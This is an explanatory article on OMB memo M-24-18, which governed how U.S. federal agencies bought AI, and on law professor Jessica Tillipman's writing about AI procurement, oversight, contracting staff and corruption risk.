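# Jessica Tillipman on OMB memo M-24-18 and the federal government's rules for buying AI

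## What was M-24-18, and where does Tillipman discuss it?

M-24-18 was a memo that told federal executive agencies how to buy artificial intelligence. It came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind those agencies. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed it on 24 September 2024, in the last months of the Biden administration, and OMB replaced it under President Trump on 3 April 2025. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at the George Washington University Law School, studies the law of government purchasing and has written about AI's place in it since 2022. Her publication list has no article devoted to the memo, so readers have to look for her view of it in essays on related subjects.

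A White House fact sheet put federal purchasing at more than $750 billion a year, and purchases of information technology at more than $100 billion in 2023. Agencies get much of their AI from outside the government. Jason Miller, then OMB's deputy director, told reporters that agencies would probably buy AI or have a contractor build it, FedScoop reported when the memo came out.

### How an agency buys something

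In *Accelerating the Future*, Novak, Bouffard and Miles (2025) divide a federal purchase into nine steps. An agency buying software to sort applications for a disability benefit, for example, first works out what the software must do, looks at what companies sell, and chooses a strategy for the purchase. It then publishes a solicitation, its request for offers, which sets out the terms of the planned contract and the criteria for choosing a winner. Companies send in proposals, evaluators judge them against the criteria, and the agency awards the contract. Someone then has to check that the software does what the vendor promised, until the agency closes the contract and records what it learned. Novak and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the Defense Department took 309 days on average to award a complex service contract.

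The contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign and manage the contract. Program managers and engineers cannot commit the government to pay for software or change the contract's terms later. In a competitive purchase, a "source selection authority", often the contracting officer, makes the final choice. Tillipman explains in her February 2026 essay *Abdicated Judgment* that this person must exercise independent judgment and document the reasons. A losing company can challenge the award at the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which will look for those reasons in the record.

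An agency has less bargaining power after it signs a contract. It can still change the contract, but the vendor will usually want to be paid for extra work. An agency that wants test results or a right to audit the system is better off asking for them in the solicitation, while several companies are still competing for the contract.

### Statutes, the FAR and OMB memos

Congress sets the highest-level rules by statute, and they last until Congress changes them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, ranks below the statutes. Its rules reach vendors through standard clauses that contracting officers put into contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes it as a default framework for contract clauses and for resolving disputes. Amending the FAR normally requires publishing a proposal and taking public comments, which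 can take years.

An OMB memo is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the rest. Young could issue M-24-18 without a vote in Congress or an amendment to the FAR, and a later director could withdraw it just as easily. In a footnote to *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Young (2024) wrote that the memo "governs only agencies' own procurement of AI" and created no rights or obligations for contractors or the public. A vendor could therefore breach a contract clause that an agency had written because of the memo, but not the memo itself.

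For contracts already running, that meant modifying the contract. In *OMB Issues AI Acquisition Guidance*, Stephen Bacon, a lawyer who represents government contractors, expected the agency and vendor to negotiate the modification, including its price. If the talks failed, the agency might order the change under the contract's "Changes" clause, and if the vendor could not or would not comply, the agency might terminate the contract. Bacon thought the memo would very likely lead to FAR amendments with standard AI clauses. Young committed OMB only to working with members of the council that writes the FAR, among others, to determine whether agencies needed further direction and in what form.

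### Where the memo came from and what it covered

M-24-18 has its legal basis in the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in late 2022. The Act required OMB's director to develop an "initial means" of ensuring that AI contracts dealt with privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the ownership and security of data, and other matters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, then required OMB to find a way to bring agencies' AI contracts into line with its forthcoming guidance on their use of AI. OMB had 180 days from issuing that guidance to do so, as its *Request for Information* (2024) recounts. It issued the guidance, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 and published its request for public views on procurement the next day, allowing a month for replies. Young signed M-24-18 exactly 180 days after M-24-10.

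The stricter parts of M-24-18 depend on two categories defined in M-24-10. Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, opportunities or access to services. The benefit-sorting software above would probably qualify. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum risk-management practices to both, with some extensions and waivers, and M-24-18 incorporated those practices into the contracts.

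M-24-18 applied to nearly the whole executive branch, including the independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had excluded from its definition of an agency. It did not apply to the intelligence agencies, or to AI acquired as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons, military command and classified networks. This exclusion limits how much of Tillipman's later work applies to the memo. *Military AI Policy by Contract* discusses the Pentagon's arrangements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, but M-24-18 would not have governed those arrangements where they involve classified networks, even if it had stayed in force.

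The memo applied to AI that covered agencies acquired either alone or as part of a larger product, except when the AI was embedded in a "common commercial product." Young told agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that corrects spelling would likely fall within the exception, but one customized for the agency or used mainly for its AI likely would not. Young also excluded most AI acquired for research, and AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally in work that does not call for it.

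Bacon predicted that vendors and agencies would struggle to classify products correctly under these distinctions. For example, an office suite that gains an AI assistant in an update is on general sale and is mostly not AI, but an agency might pay for the new version largely to get the assistant.

Agencies had to identify their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI by 1 November 2024, only 29 days after OMB made the memo public on 3 October. By 1 December, they had to bring those contracts into compliance with M-24-10 and the sections of M-24-18 specific to such AI. New contracts for such AI had to be consistent with both memos in full.

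For all other AI contracts, the memo took effect on 23 March 2025, 180 days after Young issued it. It applied to any contract resulting from a solicitation issued on or after that day, and to any option to renew or extend an older contract that an agency exercised after that day. An existing contract with no option falling due could continue as before.

OMB replaced the memo eleven days later. The deadline for following the rules on rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had passed four months earlier, but few solicitations can have gone out under the general rules, so Tillipman and others have little practice by which to judge those rules.

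### Tillipman and her writing on AI procurement

Tillipman came to AI procurement from government contracts and anti-corruption law. She clerked for a judge of the Court of Federal Claims, then practiced government contracts law and white-collar criminal defense at Jenner & Block. Her GW Law faculty profile, *Jessica Tillipman*, lists her intersecting fields as the governance of AI in government contracting, procurement fraud, and anti-corruption and compliance. She has testified before Congress on fraud and conflicts of interest, and she co-edited the *Routledge Handbook of Public Procurement Corruption* (2024).

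Her interest in AI began on the hopeful side. She first looked at it as a tool that could reduce the risks of purchasing. According to GW TAI (2026), the university's trustworthy-AI initiative, her focus shifted after she found instances of AI exploitation and saw U.S. regulation change. She now worries that contracting practices, such as accepting a vendor's commercial terms with limited audit rights, make opaque systems more opaque still. The change is visible in the titles on her publication list, GW Law's *Tillipman, Jessica* (2021), which the school has updated with entries up to August 2026. It includes these pieces on AI and procurement:

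- June 2022, *The Regulatory Review*: *Using AI to Reduce Performance Risk in U.S. Procurement*, on digital technology as a help in managing the goals of federal purchasing.
- Summer 2024, *Issues in Science and Technology*: *How to Procure AI Systems that Respect Rights*, on protecting people's rights when governments buy AI.
- 2026, *Public Contract Law Journal*: *Buying Blind*, on corruption risk and weakening oversight in federal AI purchases.
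- 2026, *The Government Contractor*: *Governance as a "Blocker"*, on the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 and its plan to waive oversight steps that slow deployment.
- 2026, *The Government Contractor*: *Twenty-Five Cent AI*, on the hidden costs of promotional prices for AI.
- 12 February 2026, *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*: *Abdicated Judgment*, on AI tools that evaluate companies' proposals and the legal demand for a human decision with reasons.
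- 2 March 2026, *Nextgov/FCW*: *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, on the vendor's side of the bargain.
- 10 March 2026, *Lawfare*: *Military AI Policy by Contract*, on the use of negotiated agreements to govern military AI.
- 18 March 2026, *Lawfare*: *The GSA's Draft AI Clause is Governance by Sledgehammer*, on a contract clause proposed by the General Services Administration (GSA), the largest civilian buying agency.
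- 23 June 2026, *Lawfare*: *"Voluntary" Until the Government is Your Customer*, on commitments that stop being optional for companies that sell to the government.
- 11 August 2026, *Lawfare*: *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, on the second version of that clause.

The list has no stand-alone article on M-24-18, and the dates partly explain why. The summer 2024 piece dates from the months before Young signed the memo, and the next entries on AI are from 2026, when the memo was no longer in effect. In between, Tillipman published on other subjects, including the neglect of the government's purchasing staff and a court ruling on criminal fraud.

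### What she said at the time

She had a public occasion to discuss the memo on 18 October 2024, fifteen days after its release, when the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade body, held a symposium on AI in defense purchasing. The speaker page, NDIA's *Jessica Tillipman*, lists her for a panel on "Regulatory and Policy Barriers to the Use of AI in Acquisition" and includes a biography but no remarks. The event description, NDIA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Acquisition Symposium* (2024), is about using AI as a purchasing tool, while M-24-18 dealt with buying AI itself. Novak and colleagues, whose paper draws on the symposium, discuss policy barriers such as the decisions that only a government official may make and the limits on putting sensitive data into public chatbots. They don't attribute any of that discussion to Tillipman or mention the memo.

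Her podcast, *Beyond the FAR*, covered other subjects while the memo was in force. CastFox's *Beyond the FAR* lists episodes on trade in October 2024, fraud in December, and protectionism and contractors' conflicts of interest in February 2025. On 24 September 2025, a year to the day after Young signed the memo, an episode on AI in public procurement had Tillipman and the Bristol law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells comparing American and European approaches. A later episode, which Pod Engine's *Beyond the FAR Podcast* dates to 22 October 2026, is titled "Buying AI: Data Rights, Agentic Risks, and the Future of Federal Procurement". The CastFox descriptions, which run to May 2026, do not mention M-24-18, but they are only a few sentences long and could easily omit a passing remark.

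Like the symposium, her radio interviews address AI as a tool for government buyers. On Federal News Network's *Grading the FAR Overhaul*, broadcast in December 2025, she assessed the Trump administration's rewriting of the FAR and discussed the risks and opportunities of using AI in procurement operations.

Of the 2026 essays, *Abdicated Judgment* doesn't name M-24-18 but cites its replacement, M-25-22. Tillipman writes that M-25-22 "professes a commitment to responsible AI procurement" which GSA's cut-price deals with AI companies undermine. Her criticism is about the later memo's promise and GSA's conduct, so it can't be assumed to apply to M-24-18. *Military AI Policy by Contract* names neither memo.

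## What did the memo require of agencies and vendors?

M-24-18 bound agencies directly and vendors only through their contracts with agencies. Young used "must" or "shall" for commands and "should" for recommendations. Some provisions fall in between. An agency that "must consider" a contract term may still leave it out, and an agency that must do something "where practicable" may conclude that it isn't practicable.

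To see how the provisions fit together, suppose that OMB had left the memo in force and a federal agency wanted to buy a tool to help decide disability benefit claims. The tool would read each claim file and recommend approving the claim, denying it or asking for more evidence. A claims officer would make the decision. Real agencies have comparable tools. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then federal chief information officer, reported that the Social Security Administration was using AI to support the people who decide disability claims.

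The table follows the hypothetical purchase through the memo's numbered sections. Young mostly addressed agencies as a whole, so the second column lists the officials who would usually do the work.

| Stage | Who acts | Sections | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chief AI officer, privacy officials, program staff | 3(a), 4(a), 4(b)(i), 4(c)(vi) | Answers about any AI in its product |
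| Solicitation and choice of vendor | Contracting officer, evaluators | 4(d)(i)–(ii), 4(e)(i), 5(b) | Information on data, models and performance |
| Signing the contract | Contracting officer | 4(c)(iii)–(v), 4(d), 4(e)(ii), 5(a) | Agreement to the terms |
| Testing before launch | Program staff, independent reviewers | 4(d)(iii) | Access to the tool, or detailed test results |
| Daily use | Program staff | 4(d)(iii)–(v), 4(e) | Monitoring results, incident reports, help with appeals |
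| End of the contract | Contracting officer, program staff | 5(a) | Data, documentation and training for staff |

### Classifying the tool

The agency first has to determine whether the tool is rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, because the strictest contract terms depend on the result. The full definitions of both terms are in M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

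AI is rights-impacting only if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization and the decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect. The affected rights include privacy, and the affected opportunities include housing, credit and employment. Safety-impacting AI includes systems whose output directly produces an action, and the definition also covers the safety of strategic assets such as high-value property and classified information.

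OMB listed purposes for which it presumed AI to be rights-impacting, including decisions about eligibility for critical government services. The presumption applies if the AI controls or "significantly influence[s]" the outcome. The agency might argue that the claims tool is not rights-impacting because a person makes every decision, but a recommendation that claims officers usually follow would meet that test.

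The agency's chief AI officer can still overturn the presumption through a documented risk assessment of this particular system in its context, perhaps by showing that officers write down their own decisions before they see the tool's output. The chief AI officer may not delegate the decision to overturn the presumption and must report it to OMB within 30 days. In the hypothetical case, the agency accepts that the tool is rights-impacting.

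### Planning the purchase

Every agency must have procedures that set out who first reviews a planned AI purchase, which experts take part, and when a decision must go to someone more senior. By 23 March 2025, chief AI officers had to report their progress to OMB and submit a plan for coordinating with the heads of acquisition, information technology, information security, finance and privacy, among others. When the benefits office proposes the claims tool, these procedures should bring in the right people before anyone drafts a solicitation.

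The privacy provisions are among the firmest in this part of the memo. The agency "shall" involve its senior privacy official and privacy staff while it works out what the tool must do and before it issues the solicitation. It must also give the privacy program enough resources to help develop the contract terms. The claim files contain medical records, so privacy staff would want to know early what the vendor could see and keep. Young only recommended that agencies consider privacy protection as a criterion for choosing the winning vendor.

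The agency must also estimate what the tool will cost to run, including oversight, risk management, maintenance and corrections. AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than other software because of "drift." For example, next year's claims may differ from the ones the vendor used to build the tool, and its recommendations may get worse.

The agency must then disclose in the solicitation, where practicable, that it plans a rights-impacting use. The memo also recommends, but doesn't require, that agencies consider making vendors report any AI they propose to use when the agency hasn't asked for AI, and that contracts require vendors to notify the agency before adding new AI features. These provisions would help an agency that thought it was buying ordinary case-management software.

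An agency may also decide to change how it uses a product. If it had bought the tool only to index medical records, then decided to use it to recommend denials, the agency would have to update the contract to include the terms for rights-impacting AI.

### What the vendor must disclose

For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, agencies must ensure that vendors provide the information needed to monitor the system and carry out M-24-10. Young listed eight categories of information and told agencies that they "must consider" whether to require each one:

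- performance figures, including real-world results for particular demographic groups;
- the source, selection and quality of the training data, the period it covers, and any filters applied to it;
- the methods and results of any evaluation of the program that delivers the AI;
- similar facts about the testing data, including how far it overlaps with the training data;
- how the system uses and retains the data that users put in, and whether the vendor can see it;
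- the AI models inside the product, with their versions, capabilities and safeguards, as far as the vendor knows them;
- the system's intended purpose, known limitations and likely unintended consequences;
- measures of how well the system protects data in storage and in transit.

If the agency needs an item to satisfy a legal or policy requirement, it must do more than consider that item. It must write it into the solicitation or contract. One such policy, M-24-10, requires the agency to complete an impact assessment before using the claims tool. The assessment must record where the data came from, how representative it is, and whether it covers the range of cases the tool will handle. If the agency can't get the data after a reasonable effort, it must get an adequate description from the vendor. If the vendor refused to describe the past claims behind its model, the agency could not finish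 the assessment and, without a waiver, could not use the tool.

Agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses, and Bacon warned contractors that what they disclose about how a system works could appear in it.

Other documentation provisions apply to AI contracts generally. The contract must address how the vendor will comply with data-management rules, including rules on disclosing the use of copyrighted material in training data. The agency should also secure the documentation and access it needs to understand how the vendor trained the model. It can choose to ask for training logs detailed enough to reproduce or verify the training.

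Young also encouraged agencies to make vendors show their products working, in live demonstrations or pilots with several competitors. M-24-10 makes this easier because its minimum practices do not apply when an agency uses AI solely to evaluate a possible purchase, outside real-world conditions. An agency could therefore have three vendors run their tools on closed claims before it had completed an impact assessment for any of them.

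### The government's data

The vendor could use the agency's claim files to improve a product it sells to insurers. Agencies must include contract terms that set out who owns what, and must check that the vendor's terms of service and licenses give the government the rights it needs over its own data. Their approach to intellectual property must also protect federal information that vendors use to develop and operate AI.

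The memo recommends a specific ban on training but does not require it, although Bacon describes it as mandatory. Young listed the ban among "best practices" and wrote that the contract "should permanently prohibit" the use of agency inputs and the system's outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI. An agency could sign a contract without the ban if it protected federal information in some other way.

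### Testing and monitoring

Before claims officers start using the tool, M-24-10 requires the agency to finish the impact assessment, test the tool in conditions close to real use, and have the results reviewed by officials who were not directly involved in developing the tool. Because the tool is rights-impacting, the agency must also check whether it performs significantly worse for some demographic groups and consult the communities it affects.

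M-24-18 turns these duties into contract terms. The contract must either give the agency enough access and time for real-world testing, or require the vendor to test the tool and regularly supply the results, in enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce them if practicable. The second option is easier for an agency with few technical staff, but the vendor is then testing its own product.

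For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, and the vendor should not have access to that data, as far as practicable. A vendor that had seen the test claims could tune the tool to do well on them. The agency in the example might set aside several thousand closed claims and never send them to the vendor. The contract must not prevent the agency from disclosing how it tested the tool or what it found. Where appropriate, the vendor must give the agency the results of tests for discrimination.

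Once the tool is in use, the contract must let the agency monitor it regularly, for example every quarter, and must specify which tests the vendor will run and how often. M-24-10 also requires a human review, with new real-world testing, at least once a year and after any significant modification. If the vendor replaces the claims tool's model and this significantly changes the tool, the agency has to test it again.

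The provisions on fixing problems are looser. Agencies must have "the ability" to reduce risks and improve performance throughout the contract, but they only "should consider" the terms that would give them this ability. For example, a contract could require the vendor to retrain a model that behaves badly, to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to go back to the old version if the new one fails. The agency can always stop using the tool, and must do so if it cannot sufficiently carry out the required practices, unless a waiver applies.

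### Incident reports and appeals

Agencies must, "to the greatest extent practicable," require vendors to have a process for reporting serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. Suppose an update makes the tool misread scanned medical forms, so that it recommends denying valid claims, and the vendor's engineers conclude on Monday morning that something has gone seriously wrong. If the contract includes the memo's main deadline of 72 hours, the vendor has until Thursday morning to tell the agency.

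The text also lets an agency's contract require reporting in "a timely manner based on the severity of the incident" instead of within 72 hours. Each agency sets its own criteria for a serious incident. Young's examples include unintended outcomes that directly harm rights or safety, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of life. If the agency adopted the first of these, wrongful denials would probably count, but a fault that officers caught before denying anyone might not.

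Lawyers who advise vendors noticed how much the memo left open. Miller & Chevalier's *OMB's New Guidance on AI Procurement Prioritizes Security and Competition* (2024) told clients that "serious" and "malfunction" were still undefined. Covington (2024), another law firm, pointed out that the memo encouraged agencies to harmonize their criteria but did not require it, and that the government had not managed to harmonize its much older rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. A vendor with six agency customers might therefore have to work with six definitions. Wiley's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* (2024) noted that the AI deadline could also add to those that contractors already had for cyber incidents.

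Under M-24-10, a claimant whose application fails has rights against the agency, not the vendor. The agency must notify people when its use of AI leads to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. Where practicable, it must also offer to have a person reconsider the decision and let people choose to deal with a person instead of the AI.

The agency may need the vendor's help to provide notices and handle appeals. A claimant who appeals will want to know why the tool recommended denial, and the vendor may hold the only record of which documents the tool used. M-24-18 says the contract "must include" any requirements for access, information or documentation that the agency needs for notices and appeals. The agency should also identify what the vendor will have to do and consider setting deadlines.

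### Leaving the vendor

Under the memo, agencies' contractual requirements must reflect six principles against vendor lock-in, "where relevant and practicable." How easily an agency can later switch to a competitor's tool depends largely on the terms it negotiated at the start.

The vendor must pass on what it knows by training agency staff and documenting the system well enough for another company to take it over or build on it. It must also make data and models portable by keeping them in a form that others can use without converting them or building a separate storage system. The agency also gets appropriate rights to code, data and models "first produced" under the contract. For the claims tool, these rights could cover the labels the vendor added to old claims and a model it built for the agency. They would not obviously cover a general model the vendor had already developed, so the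 agency might still have to replace that part.

Under the other principles, licenses must not unduly restrict how the agency can use the system. The vendor must agree to requests for transparent pricing over the system's whole life, including offering services without "egress fees," which some cloud companies charge for taking data out. The contract must not limit the sharing of this pricing information with other agencies unless the law forbids sharing, the information is classified, or the agency's senior procurement executive approves secrecy for a compelling business reason after consulting the White House's procurement policy chief.

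The provisions on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use information, are mostly recommendations. Agencies should assess interoperability when they research the market and evaluate vendors, and Young "strongly encouraged" them to make it a criterion for choosing the winner. Agencies could favor practices such as well-defined software interfaces, open-source licenses, and pricing without bulk deals, minimum spending or exclusive discounts that concentrate purchases with one vendor. Covington expected negotiations over data rights to become more contentious as agencies tried to keep more of those rights.

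### Generative AI and biometrics

The memo's mandatory terms for generative AI apply to "general use enterprise-wide" systems. These are broadly capable systems that an agency buys for purposes it can't define in advance, either for several parts of the agency or through a shared contract. An office chatbot for a whole department would qualify. Using a large language model to summarize medical records would not by itself bring the claims tool under these terms, but Young strongly encouraged agencies to apply them to narrower generative tools where appropriate.

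A contract for the department's chatbot must require the vendor to document how it trained and evaluated the system, and to provide the results of "red-teaming," in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The vendor must use best practices to prevent harmful and illegal output. It must also make realistic AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable, for example with watermarks. That requirement would not apply to text, such as a denial letter the chatbot drafted.

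Agencies must use evidence to compare the available products and must not favor a product over an open-source one merely because it is proprietary. They "must consider" requiring safeguards against unlawful use, such as monitoring tools or having the system refuse prohibited requests. They should also consider the system's environmental impact. If claims officers began using the chatbot to recommend denials, the agency would also need the contract terms for rights-impacting AI.

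The claims tool might use biometrics, checking applicants' identities by comparing their faces with photographs. The contract should then require verification that the system was not trained on unlawfully collected data and is accurate enough across different groups. Where practicable, the vendor should submit the facial recognition system to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, for evaluation. The system should also have an adjustable threshold for declaring a match and keep detailed logs for audits.

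Covington describes several of these as things agencies must require. The memo's appendix may encourage this reading because it lists the biometric provision in a schedule of "requirements," but even there the provision is worded with "should."

### Sharing between agencies

The memo directed the council of agencies' chief AI officers to identify what information agencies should collect and share about their AI purchases, so that they could learn from one another. At a minimum, the council should consider sample contract clauses, vendor disclosures, testing methods, and lessons from both failed and successful purchases. Agency officials should work together to collect this material, and GSA should explore ways to make it available online.

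The federal chief information officer and the procurement policy chief also had to set up a cross-council working group, or designate an existing one, to examine recurring problems in AI purchases. The group would pass its findings to the officials who manage the government's IT purchasing and its relations with IT vendors. The memo did not let the group impose a standard contract.

### What agencies could decide for themselves

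An agency that finds one of M-24-10's minimum practices unworkable for the claims tool can ask its chief AI officer for a waiver. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall or would unacceptably hamper the agency's essential work. As with a decision to overturn the rights-impacting presumption, the officer can't delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The waiver doesn't need OMB's prior approval, but the agency must publish a summary of it with the justification, as far as the law allows.

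OMB itself had to grant extensions, which gave agencies up to one more year to comply. Agencies had to apply before 15 October 2024, less than two weeks after M-24-18 became public. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* lists more than 1,700 AI uses as of 16 December 2024. Agencies had classified 227 of them as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, and 206 of those had received an extension.

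Agencies may still have applied some safeguards to those 206 uses. Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the high-risk uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent, so an agency might have needed an extension for only one or two missing practices. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. These figures measure compliance with M-24-10, not with the contract terms in M-24-18, and agencies had developed about half of all the reported uses in-house.

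Agencies also had to decide the wording of their contracts. M-24-18 contains no model clauses, and many of its requirements depend on words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate." One agency could satisfy the rule on access for testing by requiring two months with a working copy of the claims tool before launch, while another could accept a detailed report from the vendor every six months.

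## What does Tillipman think rules for buying AI need, and where do they fall short?

M-24-18 left each agency to turn words like "sufficient" and "appropriate" into contract terms, and much of that work would have gone to contracting officers. A few months before Young signed the memo, Tillipman warned against giving those officials more work, in a reply to two writers who wanted the government to refuse AI that ignores human rights.

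### The proposal she answered

*Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, a spring 2024 essay by Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu in *Issues in Science and Technology*, opens with the arrest of Randal Reid. Police in Georgia arrested him in 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man in surveillance footage. He spent a week in jail. As far as Hickok and Hu knew, the Louisiana sheriff's office had bought the software without assessing its performance or the harm it might do.

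Under their proposal, an agency would have to show that an AI system works in its intended setting and does the job better than other methods. It would also examine the assumptions behind the system and the likely effects on communities. The agency could not buy the system if it foresaw harms and found no way to mitigate them. The people affected would also need enough information to challenge the results.

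Hickok and Hu wanted a ban on systems without a scientific basis, such as software that claims to read emotions from biometric data. Under their proposal, vendors would have to support their claims with peer-reviewed research and make information about their training data and testing open to public inquiry. Evaluators would give a human rights assessment as much weight as the other major criteria.

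They argued that all this had to happen before the award, because the buyer has more leverage while it is still specifying the work. M-24-18 later did part of this by putting requests for information and testing into the solicitation and the contract. But agencies still only had to finish M-24-10's impact assessment before using the AI, not before buying it. Most vendor disclosures would also have gone to the agency, not directly to the public.

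### Her reply

Tillipman's answer appeared that summer as one of three replies in *How to Procure AI Systems That Respect Rights*. She compared the proposal to adding an item to her colleague Steve Schooner's 2002 list of nine goals and constraints of a government purchasing system, which included competition, integrity, transparency, efficiency and best value. She agreed that taxpayers' money should promote human rights and wrote that, in theory, the proposal "sounds wonderful."

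Tillipman objected that much of the work would fall to contracting officers, whom she described as a dwindling group, long overworked and short of resources. She thought any framework that added to their burdens was "doomed to fail." For the disability-claims tool, a contracting officer might have to arrange a public consultation and weigh a human rights assessment, on top of negotiating the price and data rights.

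Hickok and Hu saw part of this problem. They wanted peer-reviewed research because procurement teams could not be expected to judge vendors' claims on their own, and they called for training in buying AI.

Hickok and Hu were less worried about losing suppliers, since they found it hard to imagine successful businesses leaving such a big market unserved. Tillipman replied that the government's supplier base had been shrinking for decades. She wrote that burdensome requirements lead existing contractors to pass up opportunities and deter new ones from entering. The two sides may have had different companies in mind. A large vendor can spread the cost of documentation over many contracts, while a company with ten employees may have only one contract. Tillipman criticized them for dismissing the concern without data, but her short reply contains no figures either.

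Tillipman recommended that reformers persuade buyers by publishing in the industry's journals, speaking at its conferences, and explaining how a purchase can end up harming people's rights. In the essay's abstract, Tillipman (2024) argued that lasting reform would come from working steadily with the people who do the buying, not from new mandates. This is the weaker half of her reply, because a contracting officer who is persuaded that test data matter still needs a way to get them from a vendor who refuses.

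The other two replies disagreed about law. An engineering professor at Arizona State University shared Tillipman's dislike of extra process, but mainly because AI changes faster than regulation can. A law professor at William & Mary supported Hickok and Hu and argued that OMB's guidance, which she classed as "soft law," needed statutes alongside it. Tillipman's 2026 writing is closer to the law professor's view.

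### Who would do the work?

Tillipman returned to the subject of the federal acquisition workforce in 2025, as the Trump administration was cutting federal staff. In *Institutional Amnesia and the Neglect of the Federal Acquisition Workforce*, she and Schooner argue that procurement reformers habitually change procedures and neglect the people who must follow them. They think a serious effort to recruit and develop staff would probably improve results more than anything else. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman describes the workforce as smaller, more junior and less experienced than in earlier generations, with few people who know AI well.

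Evidence of a shortage of AI expertise predates those cuts. In an April 2024 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird found that agencies lacked the capacity to evaluate vendors properly and relied on the vendors themselves, even to identify and reduce bias. The bodies that make policy for the whole government also lacked expertise and struggled to give agencies enough detail.

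M-24-18 did address the problem, with an appendix of steps to give purchasing staff the training and skills to acquire AI (OMB, 2024). The law firm Mintz (2024) pointed clients to the memo's plan for agencies to share templates and lessons from past purchases. A good template could save a contracting officer from drafting a testing clause alone. But a memo cannot appropriate money for more staff, and this one gave existing staff many new things to negotiate and check. Tillipman's 2024 objection seems to apply to M-24-18, although she raised it before the memo's release and about a different, more demanding proposal.

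Her fear for small suppliers fits the memo less well. Wiley, a law firm that advises contractors, told clients in *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* that the memo sought to lower barriers for small businesses and companies new to government work. The firm also expected the lessons agencies shared to lead to new contract provisions and performance requirements. A small vendor might therefore have found it easier to compete for a contract but more expensive to carry it out.

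### The argument of *Buying Blind*

In her 2026 article *Buying Blind*, Tillipman treats the purchase of AI as a corruption risk. According to the abstract, AI increases traditional corruption risks and adds new ones that existing oversight cannot handle well. Recent federal policies have also sped up the adoption of AI and narrowed regulatory oversight, leaving "regulation by contract" as the main way to impose safeguards. She considers contract regulation profoundly inadequate because agencies are buying AI without sufficient transparency, audit rights or testing requirements.

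Corruption could be harder to detect when an agency has no right to audit its AI tools. Suppose an agency uses an AI tool to score companies' proposals, and an employee of the tool's vendor adjusts it to favor a friend's company. An official who changed the scores by hand might leave emails and altered documents for investigators to find. With the tool, the evidence might be in settings and logs that the agency can't see under the vendor's license.

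However, a bad purchase isn't always corrupt. In a 2026 podcast about the article, summarized by the Compliance Podcast Network's *FCPA Compliance Report*, Tillipman warned against conflating fraud with waste and abuse. An agency that buys a chatbot nobody uses has wasted money, but perhaps without any fraud.

Tillipman argues that gaps in the contract become risks in daily operation, and that they get harder to close as the agency comes to depend on the system. She therefore rejects the idea that governance holds innovation back. She argues that governance keeps markets fair and transparent and builds the trust agencies need to keep using AI.

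The abstract does not mention M-24-18. It criticizes policies that narrowed oversight, whereas M-24-18 added oversight. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, published in March 2026, Tillipman dates the move toward regulation by contract to "the past year." OMB had replaced the memo eleven months before the essay came out.

### Why agencies end up with the vendor's terms

The practical difficulty is that an agency's bargaining power depends heavily on how it buys, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), which draws on *Buying Blind*.

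Agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the FAR. Part 12 limits the government's power to impose requirements that are not customary in the marketplace, so negotiations start from the vendor's standard terms. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want more money.

Other agencies get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an upgrade to software they already license. To change the terms for the AI, they would have to reopen the whole agreement. Agencies can also order from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance, but GSA's terms then apply and the agencies have little authority to change them.

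Within the FAR, Part 15 gives agencies the most room to negotiate, but it is slow, and Tillipman writes that agencies often avoid it for fast-moving AI purchases. "Other transactions," which agencies use for research, prototypes and some production, fall outside the FAR, and their terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. In 2025, the Defense Department used them for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

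M-24-18 would have faced these obstacles too. Young could tell agencies to obtain test results, but she could not rewrite Part 12 or a vendor's license by memo. The exception for common commercial products might also have exempted some of the upgrades that worry Tillipman. But a vendor can refuse one agency more easily than all of them, so if every agency had asked for the same disclosures, vendors might have started to offer them as standard.

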